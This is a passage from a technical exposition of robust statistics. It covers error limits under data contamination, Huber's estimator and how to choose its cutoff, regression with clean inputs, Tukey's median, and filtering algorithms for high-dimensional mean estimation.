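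An analyst can also use the rule to estimate how much corruption is harmless. As long as the modulus is below the clean-data error, contamination increases the error by at most a constant factor. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, this holds for up to roughly √(nd) corrupted observations out of n, ignoring constants. With 10,000 observations, that is about 100 in one dimension and about 1,000 in a hundred dimensions, where the clean-data error is larger because the sampling errors of all the coordinates add up.

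### What weaker assumptions about the clean data cost

The calculation above depended heavily on the assumption that the clean distribution is normal. Suppose the analyst knows only that its variance is at most 1. Two candidate distributions each put 94.7% of their probability at 0. The first puts the remaining 5.3% at 4.48, and the second puts it at −4.48. Both have variance 1, and their means are 0.236 and −0.236. With ε = 0.05, the contamination can put its 5% at the opposite point in each case. The observed data are then 90% zeros, 5% at 4.48 and 5% at −4.48 in both cases, so they cannot show which tail is genuine.

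No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below 0.236, more than three times the limit for a normal mean. The general formula is √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) times the largest standard deviation allowed. It is exact, because no other pair of distributions within the threshold and with this variance has means further apart. For small ε, this limit is roughly proportional to √ε, while the limit for a normal mean is roughly proportional to ε, so the ratio between them grows as contamination falls. At 1% contamination, the limits are 0.10 and 0.013, a factor of eight.

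If the clean distribution is normal, 5% of genuine values cannot lie 4.5 standard deviations from the rest, but they can if only the variance is limited. If the variance could be arbitrarily large, the two tails could lie at any distance from 0, and the irreducible error would be infinite. This is why Diakonikolas and Kane say it is impossible to estimate a mean without some restriction on the clean distribution.

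Sometimes the target is the height of a density curve at one point, such as how common incomes near $50,000 are among genuine survey respondents. In *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, Liu and Gao (2018) study this problem for densities with a known degree of smoothness, β. Roughly, β = 1 limits how steep the curve can be, and β = 2 limits how sharply its slope can change. They show that the best possible error is of the order of n^(−β/(2β+1)) or ε^(β/(β+1)), whichever is larger.

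The exponent of ε follows from the shape of the most harmful contamination. Two densities can differ by a bump at the point of interest, with a compensating dip elsewhere. If the bump has width w, smoothness limits its height to about w^β, so its area is at most about w^(β+1). Contamination can make the two densities indistinguishable if this area is no more than about ε, which allows a width of about ε^(1/(β+1)) and a height of about ε^(β/(β+1)). Smoother densities do not allow tall, narrow bumps, so contamination can hide only a smaller difference at a single point.

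The table leaves out constants. Its last column gives how many of 10,000 observations must be corrupted for the contamination term to equal the clean-data error.

| Assumption about the clean data | Target | Clean-data error | Error from contamination | Corrupted observations at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variance | Mean | n^(−1/2) | ε | 100 |
| Density with smoothness β = 2 | Height at a point | n^(−2/5) | ε^(2/3) | 40 |
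| Density with smoothness β = 1 | Height at a point | n^(−1/3) | ε^(1/2) | 22 |
| Variance below a known limit | Mean | n^(−1/2) | ε^(1/2) | 1 |

The heights and the means are in different units, so we compare how quickly their errors fall as ε falls. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the irreducible error falls by a factor of 100 for the normal mean, 22 for the density with β = 2, and only 10 in the other two rows. On clean data, the errors of the two mean estimates shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so an analyst may see no reason to care whether the data are normal or merely have a bounded variance. Under contamination, assuming only a bounded variance reduces the tolerable number of corrupted observations from about 100 to about 1.

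More dimensions make the density problem much harder. In d dimensions, Liu and Gao's contamination term becomes ε^(β/(β+d)). With β = 2 and ten dimensions, the exponent is one sixth, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 only about halves the error.

The error that contamination adds also depends on what is being estimated and how error is measured. Chen and colleagues show that when the target is the whole density curve and error is the total area between the estimate and the truth, the contamination term is only ε at any degree of smoothness. A tall, narrow bump makes a large difference at its peak but adds little area. They also give an example where error is the largest gap at any point on the curve. In a standard model of a curve observed with random noise, the contamination term is then ε^(2β/(2β+1)). They leave open whether their general construction extends to such measures of error.

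Assumptions about the contamination can also reduce the irreducible error. If the contamination's density is smooth too, it can't concentrate in a narrow spike, so it adds at most an amount of order ε to the observed density at any point. Liu and Gao show that the irreducible error is then of order ε instead of ε^(β/(β+1)). For β = 2 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.05 instead of 0.14, ignoring constants. If the analyst also knows ε and knows that the contamination has zero density at the point of interest, the error vanishes with more data. It vanishes more slowly than on clean data if the contamination is rough, because the estimate has to use observations from around the point, where contamination can still be present.

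### Three kinds of corruption in linear regression

Linear regression shows what an analyst gains by ruling out particular kinds of corruption. Suppose the clean outcome is a weighted sum of d independent standard normal inputs, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The analyst estimates the weights, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true lists of weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare the best possible errors under several assumptions about the corruption. The table shows three of these assumptions, with constants left out and the error calculated for ε = 0.1 and σ = 1.

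| Corruption | Order of the best possible error | n/d = 10,000 | n/d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination of inputs and outcomes | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Clean inputs; wrong outcomes may depend on them | σ(√(d/n) + ε/√(log(nε²/d + e))) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Oblivious noise in the outcomes | σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε) | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Here log is the natural logarithm and e ≈ 2.718. The first number in each row consists of a sampling error of about 0.01 and the error that contamination adds, which is 0.1 under Huber contamination, about 0.046 with clean inputs and about 0.001 under oblivious noise.

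Oblivious noise does so little harm because it has the same distribution at every input. In the utility example, a faulty link that adds 100 units to a random tenth of the readings raises the estimated line but does not systematically tilt it. According to the formula, the noise has the same effect as shrinking the sample. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 observations are as informative as about 8,100 clean ones, and at ε = 0.9 they are as informative as about 100. A link that replaces readings with zero does not produce oblivious noise, so only the guarantee for clean inputs applies to it.

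With clean inputs, the error eventually vanishes, but extremely slowly. To reduce the contamination term from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithm in the formula would have to reach 100, which takes about 10⁴⁵ observations per input variable. In practice, clean inputs reduce this error by a factor of two to four but do not remove it.

### Why large inputs help

The two-point argument explains why the error can vanish and why it does so slowly. Take a single input variable and two candidate slopes that differ by δ. At input x, the clean outcomes under the two slopes are centred δ|x| apart. With ε = 0.1 and unit noise, contamination can hide a gap of up to 0.28, twice the irreducible error for a normal mean. Because the inputs are clean, the contamination has to hide the gap separately at every input, and it cannot do so where |x| is greater than 0.28/δ.

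Only inputs beyond 2.8, about one in 190, can distinguish slopes that differ by 0.1. For slopes that differ by 0.05, the inputs must be beyond 5.6, which happens about once in 44 million. Halving the error therefore requires far more data. If inputs could never exceed 3, slopes up to 0.093 apart would be indistinguishable at any sample size, leaving an irreducible error of about 0.047. Many real inputs, such as outdoor temperatures, are limited in this way.

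An analyst with one input variable can exploit the large inputs by discarding every observation with |x| below some cutoff c, whereas robust methods usually discard extreme values. The analyst then runs median regression on the rest, which means finding the line with the smallest total absolute error. Contamination now causes an error of order ε/c instead of ε, but the smaller sample increases the sampling error. Diakonikolas and colleagues choose c to balance these two errors. For 10,000 observations and ε = 0.1, their cutoff is about 1.5, which keeps roughly 1,300 observations.

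Under Huber contamination, all of the roughly 1,000 corrupted observations could have inputs beyond the cutoff, where they would make up nearly half of the data.

A cutoff on the overall size of the inputs does not work when there are many input variables. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, the length of almost every input vector is within 2% of 100, so hardly any are unusually large or small. An observation can still be extreme in a particular direction, meaning for a particular weighted combination of the inputs. For each direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues' estimator uses only the observations that are extreme in that direction. If a candidate list of weights is correct, the prediction errors at each extreme should be positive about as often as negative. The estimator chooses the candidate whose worst imbalance in any direction is smallest. This achieves the error in the table but requires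 a search over all directions.

They also prove that no estimator does better by more than a constant factor. The proof needs more than two candidates. It uses at least 2^d candidate lists of weights, all pointing in different directions, and contaminations that make all of them look nearly alike. It generalises the four steps above by taking the highest of many curves instead of two.

The guarantee improves when large inputs are more frequent. If the inputs have the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially with distance from the centre, the square root around the logarithm disappears, and the error in the example falls from 0.06 to about 0.03. Under Huber contamination, the tails of the inputs do not affect the best possible rate.

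### The condition on the error rate, and a corrected proof

The gain from clean inputs requires the probability of a wrong outcome to be at most ε at every input. If the utility's meters fail in 10% of cases on average, but mostly on the coldest days, the wrong readings cluster at the extreme inputs, which the estimator relies on for information. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if ε limits only the average rate, the best possible error is again of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), as under Huber contamination. Expecting the gain therefore requires evidence about how often outcomes are wrong at extreme inputs, where there are few observations to check.

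This distinction had already led to a mistake in a 2020 paper by Geoffrey Chinot. One of its theorems states that clean inputs do not improve the best possible error in linear regression, even when every outcome has the same probability of corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues' estimator contradicts this. They traced the mistake to the contaminated distribution in the proof, which changed the distribution of the inputs, something the theorem's model does not allow. Chinot's broader conclusion holds when corruption may be concentrated on chosen inputs, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give a valid proof for that case.

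Anyone who relies on a claim that some accuracy is impossible can likewise check that the stated model allows the contamination used in the proof. For instance, a proof for Huber contamination doesn't automatically apply to data with clean inputs.

### What a feasible algorithm can achieve

The search over all directions takes too long when there are many input variables. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from their method. Their evidence concerns *statistical query* algorithms, which use averages over the data, each known to within some tolerance, rather than individual observations. Many standard methods work this way, including gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss.

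Suppose such an algorithm must achieve an error of δσ, where δ is much smaller than ε. They prove that it needs either a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of d, or a tolerance so small that it corresponds to a sample of about d^(k(ε/δ)²) observations, where k is an unspecified constant. With unlimited computing time, about (d/ε²) × e^((ε/δ)²) observations would be enough, again up to constants. Both sample sizes grow rapidly as δ shrinks, but for feasible algorithms the base of the exponential is d, the number of input variables, instead of a fixed number. An algorithm whose running time and sample size are polynomial in d therefore cannot get the error below some constant multiple of εσ.

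In the proof, the true weights point in a single unknown direction, and the corrupted outcomes mask the relationship between inputs and outcomes. At every value of the outcome, the inputs along that direction have the same mean, variance and higher moments, up to an order of about (ε/δ)², as they would if they were unrelated to the outcome. In all other directions, the inputs are unrelated to the outcome. Averages that involve only low powers of the inputs therefore reveal nothing about the unknown direction, and there are too many directions to try one by one.

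Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain a similar result for tests that calculate a polynomial of the data and compare it with a threshold. Both results cover broad classes of algorithms but not all algorithms, so they are strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast algorithm exists. Because the constants are unspecified, the results also leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve some or all of the small gain in the example, where clean inputs reduce the contamination term from 0.1 to 0.046.

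Ordinary median regression on the full sample is fast, and with clean inputs its error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), or 0.11 in the example. This is no better than the best possible error under Huber contamination, but the method is simple and available in standard software. Under Huber contamination, corrupted observations with extreme inputs can make its error arbitrarily large, even with a single input variable. When computation must be feasible, the reliable benefit of clean inputs is therefore a simpler algorithm rather than a smaller error.

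## Choosing an estimator and its cost on clean data

With unlimited data, the median has the smallest possible worst-case error for a normal mean. In a finite sample, random sampling error matters too, and the median's efficiency on clean normal data is only 64%. In his 1964 paper, Huber looked for an estimator that loses less precision than the median and still limits the error that contamination can cause.

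### Huber's estimator

Huber judged estimators by their *asymptotic variance*, which is n times the variance of the estimate in large samples. He assumed that ε and the standard deviation of P are known, and that Q is symmetric around the true centre, so that contamination makes the estimate noisier but does not shift it. He sought the estimator with the smallest asymptotic variance under the worst such Q.

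The mean does badly by this standard. Its variance is 1 − ε plus ε times the average squared value under Q. If ε = 0.05 and the corrupted values are split evenly between −10 and 10, the variance is 5.95, and it grows without limit as those values move further out.

Huber's estimate, T, minimises the total Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to k and linear beyond. Equivalently, T is the average of the data after every observation more than k away from T has been pulled in to a distance of exactly k. Since T appears in its own definition, a computer starts from the median and repeats the clipping and averaging until T settles.

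Hampel discusses a small data set from a 1905 trial of two sleeping drugs. The differences in extra sleep between the drugs were 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0 hours. The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30. To use Huber's estimator, we need a measure of spread that the 4.6 cannot distort. The median distance from the median is 0.4. We multiply it by 1.48, which makes it match the standard deviation for normal data, and get 0.59. With k = 1.40, the estimator clips at 0.83 on either side of T. It moves both 2.4 and 4.6 down to 2.21 and moves 0.0 up to 0.55, and the average is then T = 1.38. If someone had typed 46 for 4.6, the mean would be 5.72 and Huber's estimate would still be 1.38.

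### The least favourable distribution

The right k depends on ε, and it comes from working out which symmetric contamination makes the centre hardest to estimate. The resulting mixture, called the least favourable distribution, has the density

(1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k, and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. It is a normal curve in the middle with exponential tails. The total area under it must be 1, which gives

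2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

Loh's 2023 lecture slides give the same condition for clean distributions other than the normal. For the normal with ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0526. At k = 1.40 the left-hand side is 0.2139 − 0.1615 = 0.0524, so k is about 1.40.

The Huber loss is optimal because minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood under the least favourable distribution. The negative logarithm of the density above is the Huber loss plus a constant, so the centre that minimises the loss is also the one that makes the data most probable. When the data come from this distribution, no standard estimator is more precise in large samples than this maximum likelihood estimator, whose variance is 1/((1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k))), or 1.26.

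The estimator's variance is at most 1.26 under any symmetric contamination Q. This variance is the average squared error after clipping, divided by the square of the share of observations left unclipped. A corrupted observation increases the variance most when it lies beyond ±k, where it adds the maximum, k², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. The least favourable distribution already has all its contamination there, so no other symmetric Q can give a higher variance. Every other estimator has a worst-case variance of at least 1.26, because its variance under the least favourable distribution is at least that large.

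This variance is the same whether the corrupted values lie at ±2 or at ±1,000,000. The least favourable contamination is fairly mild. About 38% of it lies more than 3 standard deviations from the centre, and less than 3% lies beyond 5. Huber had expected much heavier tails. Only about a quarter of the observations beyond ±1.40 are corrupted, so deleting them all would discard about three good values for every bad one.

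Huber's estimator loses little accuracy on clean data. With k = 1.40, its variance on clean data is 1.05, an efficiency of about 95.5%, so it is about as accurate with 1,000 clean observations as the mean is with 955. The median's variance is 1.57 on clean data and 1.74 in the worst symmetric case, both higher than the corresponding variances of Huber's estimator.

### When the contamination is one-sided

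The weak point of this result is that it assumes symmetric contamination, when errors can be one-sided. Someone who forgets to stop a stopwatch only records times that are too long, and a competitor who plants fake complaints doesn't plant an equal number of fake compliments. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) stress in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* that Huber's variance theorem covers only symmetric contamination, whereas his separate result on the bias of the median allows any contamination.

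Suppose all the corrupted values lie far to the right, so that each pulls the estimate that way with the maximum force, k. Once the estimate has moved a distance t from the true centre, the clean observations pull it back with an average force of about 0.84t, because 84% of them are unclipped. The two pulls balance when 0.05 × 1.40 = 0.95 × 0.84 × t, which gives a bias of t ≈ 0.088. The median shifts by 0.066, the smallest shift possible. Clipping more tightly reduces the bias because it weakens the pull of the corrupted values more than that of the clean ones.

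The table shows the trade for ε = 0.05, in units of the clean standard deviation. Variances are multiplied by n, as before.

| Estimator | Variance on clean data | Efficiency | Worst variance, symmetric contamination | Largest shift, one-sided contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Huber, k = 2 | 1.01 | 99% | 1.31 | 0.110 |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 96% | 1.26 | 0.088 |
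| Huber, k = 1 | 1.11 | 90% | 1.28 | 0.077 |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 1.26 | 79% | 1.42 | 0.069 |
| Median | 1.57 | 64% | 1.74 | 0.066 |

With k = 1.40 and one-sided contamination, the standard error of Huber's estimator equals its bias at about 160 observations, and in larger samples the bias is the larger of the two. Its root mean squared error, which combines both, is slightly lower than the median's at 100 observations (0.143 against 0.148). The two estimators are level at about 140, and the median has the lower error at 1,000 (0.078 against 0.095) and 10,000 (0.067 against 0.089). Most modern data sets are larger than 140 observations, so the median is safer than the estimator that is optimal by Huber's variance criterion if the errors may all lie on one side.

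The Huber loss can also be justified without assuming symmetric contamination. In his doctoral thesis, Hampel asked how far a single observation can move an estimate, relative to its share of the data. Loh's slides explain his result for the normal mean: among estimators that minimise a total loss and keep this influence within a set limit, Huber's again has the smallest variance on clean data, with k determined by the limit. The maximum influence is 1.67 for k = 1.40 and 1.25 for the median. Multiplying these by ε = 0.05 gives 0.083 and 0.063, close to the exact shifts in the table. The objection therefore leaves the choice of k in doubt, but not the shape of the loss.

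### Choosing k for bias and variance together

Fraiman and colleagues let Q be any distribution and look for the estimator with the best worst-case performance, accounting for both bias and variance. One of their criteria is the error that the estimate exceeds only 5% of the time under the most harmful Q. The exact solution combines a straight line with a hyperbolic tangent and is flat beyond a cutoff. In practice it is indistinguishable from the Huber estimator with the same cutoff, because their error bounds agree to four decimal places.

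The best k now depends on the sample size as well as on ε. The values below, from Fraiman and colleagues, assume a known standard deviation.

| Observations | Best k, ε = 0.05 | Error exceeded 5% of the time | Best k, ε = 0.10 | Error exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

As the sample grows, k falls towards zero and the estimator approaches the median. When the standard deviation must be estimated robustly from the data, the best k is often somewhat smaller, but the error bounds barely change.

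This refinement reduces the error by less than the change in k suggests. By the same criterion, with 500 observations and ε = 0.05, I get an error of about 0.171 for k = 1.40, 0.163 for the median and 0.157 for the best k.

 With 100 observations, k = 1.40 costs only about 3% in accuracy.

### The Princeton simulations

All these figures rest on large-sample formulas. In the academic year 1970–71, a group at Princeton that included Tukey, Huber and Hampel used computer simulations to study small samples, and published the results in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*. Huber counts 68 estimators in the study and about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. Most samples had 20 observations, and others had 5, 10 or 40.

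The results agreed well with the existing theory. Hampel reports that estimators which pull in outlying values, such as Huber's and the trimmed mean (the average after dropping a fixed share of the data at each end), did quite well. But when very distant outliers were possible, they were needlessly less precise than estimators that gradually reduce an observation's influence to zero as its distance grows. Huber's estimator gives an observation at 1,000,000 the same influence as one at 2. On the sleep data, estimators that can ignore the 4.6 entirely give values from 1.24 to 1.29, while the robust estimators that can't ignore it give values from 1.30 to 1.40.

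A 1972 follow-up tested the common practice of rejecting outliers by a fixed rule and averaging the rest. This worked about as well as the best robust estimators when the gross errors were far from the other data. It did considerably worse when the distribution had only somewhat more mass than a normal distribution at moderate distances from the center, because a fixed rule must either keep a doubtful value at full weight or discard it.

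The choice of distributions affects such a ranking, and the group disagreed about it. Huber recalls having to persuade Tukey to include the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Tukey considered too close to normal to include. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that its tails were too long to be of practical interest. Tukey's simulation technique relied on errors formed by dividing a normal variable by an independent random variable. If the normal variable is centred at zero, these errors are symmetric, so the simulations compare variances and provide little information about the bias from one-sided contamination.

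### Stigler's test on historical measurements

Simulated data contain only the errors the programmer puts in. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, instead tested eleven estimators on old measurements of physical constants that scientists now know accurately. His twenty data sets came from measurements of the sun's parallax (which gives its distance) in 1761, the earth's density in 1798, and the speed of light around 1880. Judged against the modern values, lightly trimmed means did somewhat better than the ordinary mean, but the ordinary mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators.

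Comparing estimates with the true value doesn't separate the estimators very well on one of the best-known data sets. In 1882, the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light over a fixed path 66 times. The University of Queensland's *Historical Data Sets* gives the results as differences from 24,800 nanoseconds, with a modern value of 33.02. Two measurements, −44 and −2, lie far below the rest. The mean is 26.2 with them and 27.8 without them, and Fraiman and colleagues obtain 27.3 with a Huber-type estimator. Reducing the effect of the outliers therefore lowers the error from 6.8 to between 5 and 6. Most of the error comes from something that affected nearly all the measurements. In Huber's model, this means that P itself is centred away from the true value, which no estimator of its centre can correct.

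When measurements share an error this large, which estimator comes closest to the truth can also depend on luck. If Newcomb's two outliers had been too high instead of too low, they would have pulled the mean towards the modern value, and the mean would have looked better than the robust estimates.

The twenty data sets are not twenty independent experiments. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* points out that Stigler split the physicist Albert Michelson's 1879 measurements into five sets of 20 for convenience, and that several later researchers wrongly assumed Michelson had taken them in those sets. Conditions varied between his measurements, and on some days he made as many as ten. According to DASL's *Michelson*, an entry in a library of teaching data, the number of observations behind each of his 100 values could vary widely. If those values are averages, the averaging would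 have diluted individual gross errors before any of the eleven estimators were applied.

The mean also loses the least efficiency on careful scientific measurements. Hampel cites an analysis of nine long series of such measurements by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose results imply that the mean is 80% to 93% efficient. Even at 80%, its standard error is only 12% larger than the best possible, which would be hard to see in twenty data sets with systematic errors. Stigler's result is good evidence that robust estimators gain little on data like these, but much weaker evidence about data that nobody inspects, such as the 10,000 labelled emails, where a few per cent of gross errors can go unnoticed.

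### Setting k, and signs of a bad choice

An analyst rarely knows ε, but k = 1.40 works over a wide range of contamination rates. Huber's equation gives k = 1.95 for ε = 0.01 and k = 1.14 for ε = 0.10. Using k = 1.40 raises the worst-case variance by about 2% at ε = 0.01 and 1% at ε = 0.10. Huber also reports Tukey's view that all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same for users, which would allow any k above about 1. With several hundred observations and errors that may be one-sided, a k near 0.5 is better because the lost efficiency matters less than the bias.

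Ignoring the scale of the data when setting the threshold does more damage than choosing k = 1 or 2 instead of 1.40. The threshold should be k times the standard deviation of the clean data. If commuting times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and are recorded in minutes, a threshold of 1 means k = 0.1, and the estimator is almost the median. If the same times are recorded in hours, a threshold of 1 means k = 6. The estimator is then almost the mean, and 5% contamination can shift the estimate by 0.32 standard deviations.

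The ordinary standard deviation is a poor measure of scale here because contamination inflates it. In the opening example, where 5% of the values are at 100, it is about 22 instead of 1. Setting the threshold at 1.40 times this inflated value lets the estimate shift by 1.6 clean standard deviations. Contamination barely changes the median distance from the median, which was used for the sleep data above.

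The share of observations that the estimator clips is a useful check on the threshold. With k = 1.40, it should be about 16% on clean normal data, and about 20% if 5% of the data are corrupted and lie outside the threshold. A share of 40% suggests the threshold is too small, and a share near zero means the estimator is practically the mean.

Another check is to calculate the estimate for several values of k, including the mean and the median. If the estimate moves steadily in one direction as k grows, the contamination may be one-sided or the clean data may be skewed. With skewed clean data, the mean and the median of P differ, and the analyst has to decide which one to estimate. Small differences between the estimates are weak evidence of either. At ε = 0.05, for example, the shifts for k = 1.40 and the median differ by only 0.022, which is less than the random variation in that difference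 until the sample has about 1,000 observations.

Tukey's advice, as Huber reports it, was to use classical and robust methods side by side and to think hard when they differ enough to matter. They do on the sleep data, where the mean is 1.58 and the robust estimate is 1.38, mostly because of one patient with a value of 4.6. We can't tell from the ten numbers alone whether that value is a recording error or a real response to the drug, so the next step would be to look up the patient's record.

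## Estimating many parameters in feasible computing time

The median limits the error from contamination when we estimate a single number, but many problems require estimating thousands of numbers at once. Software that sorts emails, for example, may turn each email into a list of 10,000 numbers, so the mean of the genuine emails is a list of 10,000 parameters. Error is usually measured as the distance between the estimated list and the true one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates.

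The simplest extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose the clean data are normal, with 10,000 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.05. If every corrupted point lies 1 above the true mean in every coordinate, each median shifts by 0.066, and the total error is √10,000 × 0.066 = 6.6. The ordinary mean shifts by 0.05 in each coordinate, or 5 in total, so the median does worse here. The best possible error is a constant times ε, however many coordinates there are.

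Deleting distant points before averaging doesn't help either. The corrupted points are 100 away from the true mean, but in 10,000 dimensions almost every clean point is also within 2% of that distance, and no corrupted point looks unusual on its own. As Bahng and Zhang explain, the evidence of corruption is that the corrupted points all lie in the same direction.

### Tukey's median

In 1975 Tukey proposed a version of the median that takes every direction into account. The *depth* of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it. The deepest point is called Tukey's median, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

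The error of the deepest point doesn't grow with the dimension. With ε = 0.05, any cut through the true mean has half of the clean data on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.475. Consider a cut through a point at distance r from the true mean, perpendicular to the line joining the two. The far side holds a share 0.95 × Φ(−r) of clean data and at most 0.05 of corrupted data. This total falls below 0.475 once r exceeds 0.132, so in any dimension the deepest point lies within 0.132 of the true mean.

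The argument fails at ε = 1/3, when a distant cluster of corrupted points can be as deep as the true mean. Chen and colleagues note that one third is also the highest breakdown point that Tukey's median can have. A finite sample adds a sampling error of order √(d/n). Reducing this error to 0.05 in 10,000 dimensions takes about d/0.05² = 4 million observations, ignoring constants, but clean data would require as many.

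Depth takes too long to compute in high dimensions. To find the depth of even one candidate, a computer has to search all the directions in which a cut could face, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, just the directions that weight every coordinate by +1 or −1 number 2^10,000, which has 3,011 digits. Trying random directions doesn't work, because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the one that matters. Along a random direction, the corrupted points in the example typically lie about 1 from the clean mean instead of 100. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, compare the task to looking for a needle in an exponentially large haystack. Chen and colleagues consider their own depth-based covariance estimators practical only up to about 10 dimensions.

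### How filtering works

Until 2016, every known estimator with a feasible running time had an error of order ε√d, according to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016). Filtering, one of the methods that first achieved an error of smaller order, replaces the search over all directions with a search for the direction of greatest variance, which standard software finds quickly.

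Variance is informative because corrupted points cannot move the mean far without spreading the data out. Suppose that along some direction the corrupted points lie an average distance m from the clean mean. They make up a share ε of the data, so they shift the overall mean by Δ = εm. The variance of a mixture is the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the group means. The clean points have variance 1 and the corrupted points have variance of at least 0, so the total is at least

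(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)m² = (1 − ε)(1 + Δ²/ε).

For small ε, the corruption therefore adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If ε = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, the corrupted points lie 10 from the clean mean on average and add about 0.25/0.05 = 5. The exact minimum total variance is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, compared with 1 for clean data. In the 10,000-dimensional example, where Δ = 5, the variance in the worst direction is 476.

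By the same formula, if no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, corruption cannot have shifted the mean by more than √(ε(ε + λ)/(1 − ε)). *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound, of order ε + √(ελ), for finite samples from which a filter has already removed some points. Low variance in every direction is therefore a certificate that the mean is accurate, even if many corrupted points remain.

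The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points. The covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is below a threshold slightly above 1, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction. Remove the points beyond some cutoff, or remove points at random with probabilities proportional to their squared distances.
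5. Return to step 1.

If Δ = 0.5 and all the corrupted points are in one cluster, that cluster lies 9.5 from the overall mean. The corrupted points are 5% of the data but account for 79% of the total squared distance along that direction, so random removal removes almost four corrupted points for every clean one. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that scores only the ε fraction of points furthest out. They prove that whenever the variance exceeds the threshold, the corrupted points account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes no more clean points than corrupted ones and loses at most about εn clean points before it stops.

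### What the filter must know about the clean data

The threshold in step 3 depends on what the clean data look like. The standard requirement is *stability*, which *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) defines with two numbers, ε and δ. Removing any ε fraction of the clean data must move the mean by at most δ and leave the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. The filter's error is then of order δ. If the clean data have a known covariance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the analyst knows only an upper limit on the variance in each direction, δ is of order √ε, which matches the limit of 0.236 for a single mean at ε = 0.05.

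When the analyst knows the covariance of the clean data, rescaling makes the variance 1 in every direction. If the true standard deviation in some direction is 2 but the filter is set for 1, the filter removes natural variation as if it were corruption, and it has to discard about 36% of the genuine data to bring the standard deviation down to 1 by cutting both tails. This wastes data, and it also biases the mean if the distribution is skewed in that direction. If the analyst instead allows a variance of 3 where the true value is 1, 5% contamination can shift the mean by 0.33 without crossing the threshold.

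Estimating the covariance from the same corrupted data is hard. In 10,000 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 50 million separate entries. For normal data with unknown covariance, the 2023 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues cites evidence that feasible algorithms need about d² observations to get an error much smaller than √ε, whereas about d are enough with unlimited computing time. In 10,000 dimensions, d² is 100 million observations, compared with a multiple of 10,000 when computing time is unlimited. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) shows that an efficient algorithm can get an error below √ε with fewer than d² observations if ε falls slowly as the dimension grows. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) reports that the best combination of accuracy and sample size for efficient algorithms is still unknown for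 linear regression with normal inputs of unknown covariance.

### Adding points and replacing points

For normal data with known covariance, the basic filter's error of ε√log(1/ε) is slightly worse than the optimal order, ε. The extra factor is 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001, much smaller than the factor of √d = 100 that filtering saves. Whether an efficient algorithm can eliminate the extra factor depends on whether the adversary can remove clean data.

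The extra factor comes from the tails of the clean distribution. In any direction, about 5% of clean points lie more than 1.96 from the centre. If the corrupted points all lie about 2 from the centre on the same side, the filter cannot remove them without removing many clean points, so they shift the mean by about 0.1. With smaller ε, corrupted points can go unfiltered further out, at a distance of order √log(1/ε).

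Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues solved this problem by filtering in many perpendicular directions at once. A clean point is often at least 1.96 standard deviations from the centre in one direction, but only about one clean point in 70 million has a root mean square distance that large over 20 perpendicular directions. Their algorithm looks for about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions whose excess variance is larger than a constant times ε. If it finds enough, it removes the points that are far from the centre in these directions combined. If it finds only a few, it estimates the mean in those directions by brute force and uses the ordinary mean in the rest, where the excess variance is too small for outliers to have shifted the mean much.

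The brute-force part takes the median along each direction in a fine grid. Each median confines the true mean to a slab, and the estimate is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the intersection of the slabs. With enough computing time, still polynomial in d and 1/ε, the total error approaches 1.77ε for small ε. No estimator can guarantee an error below about 1.25ε. The factor of √2 between these errors comes from fitting a ball around the intersection.

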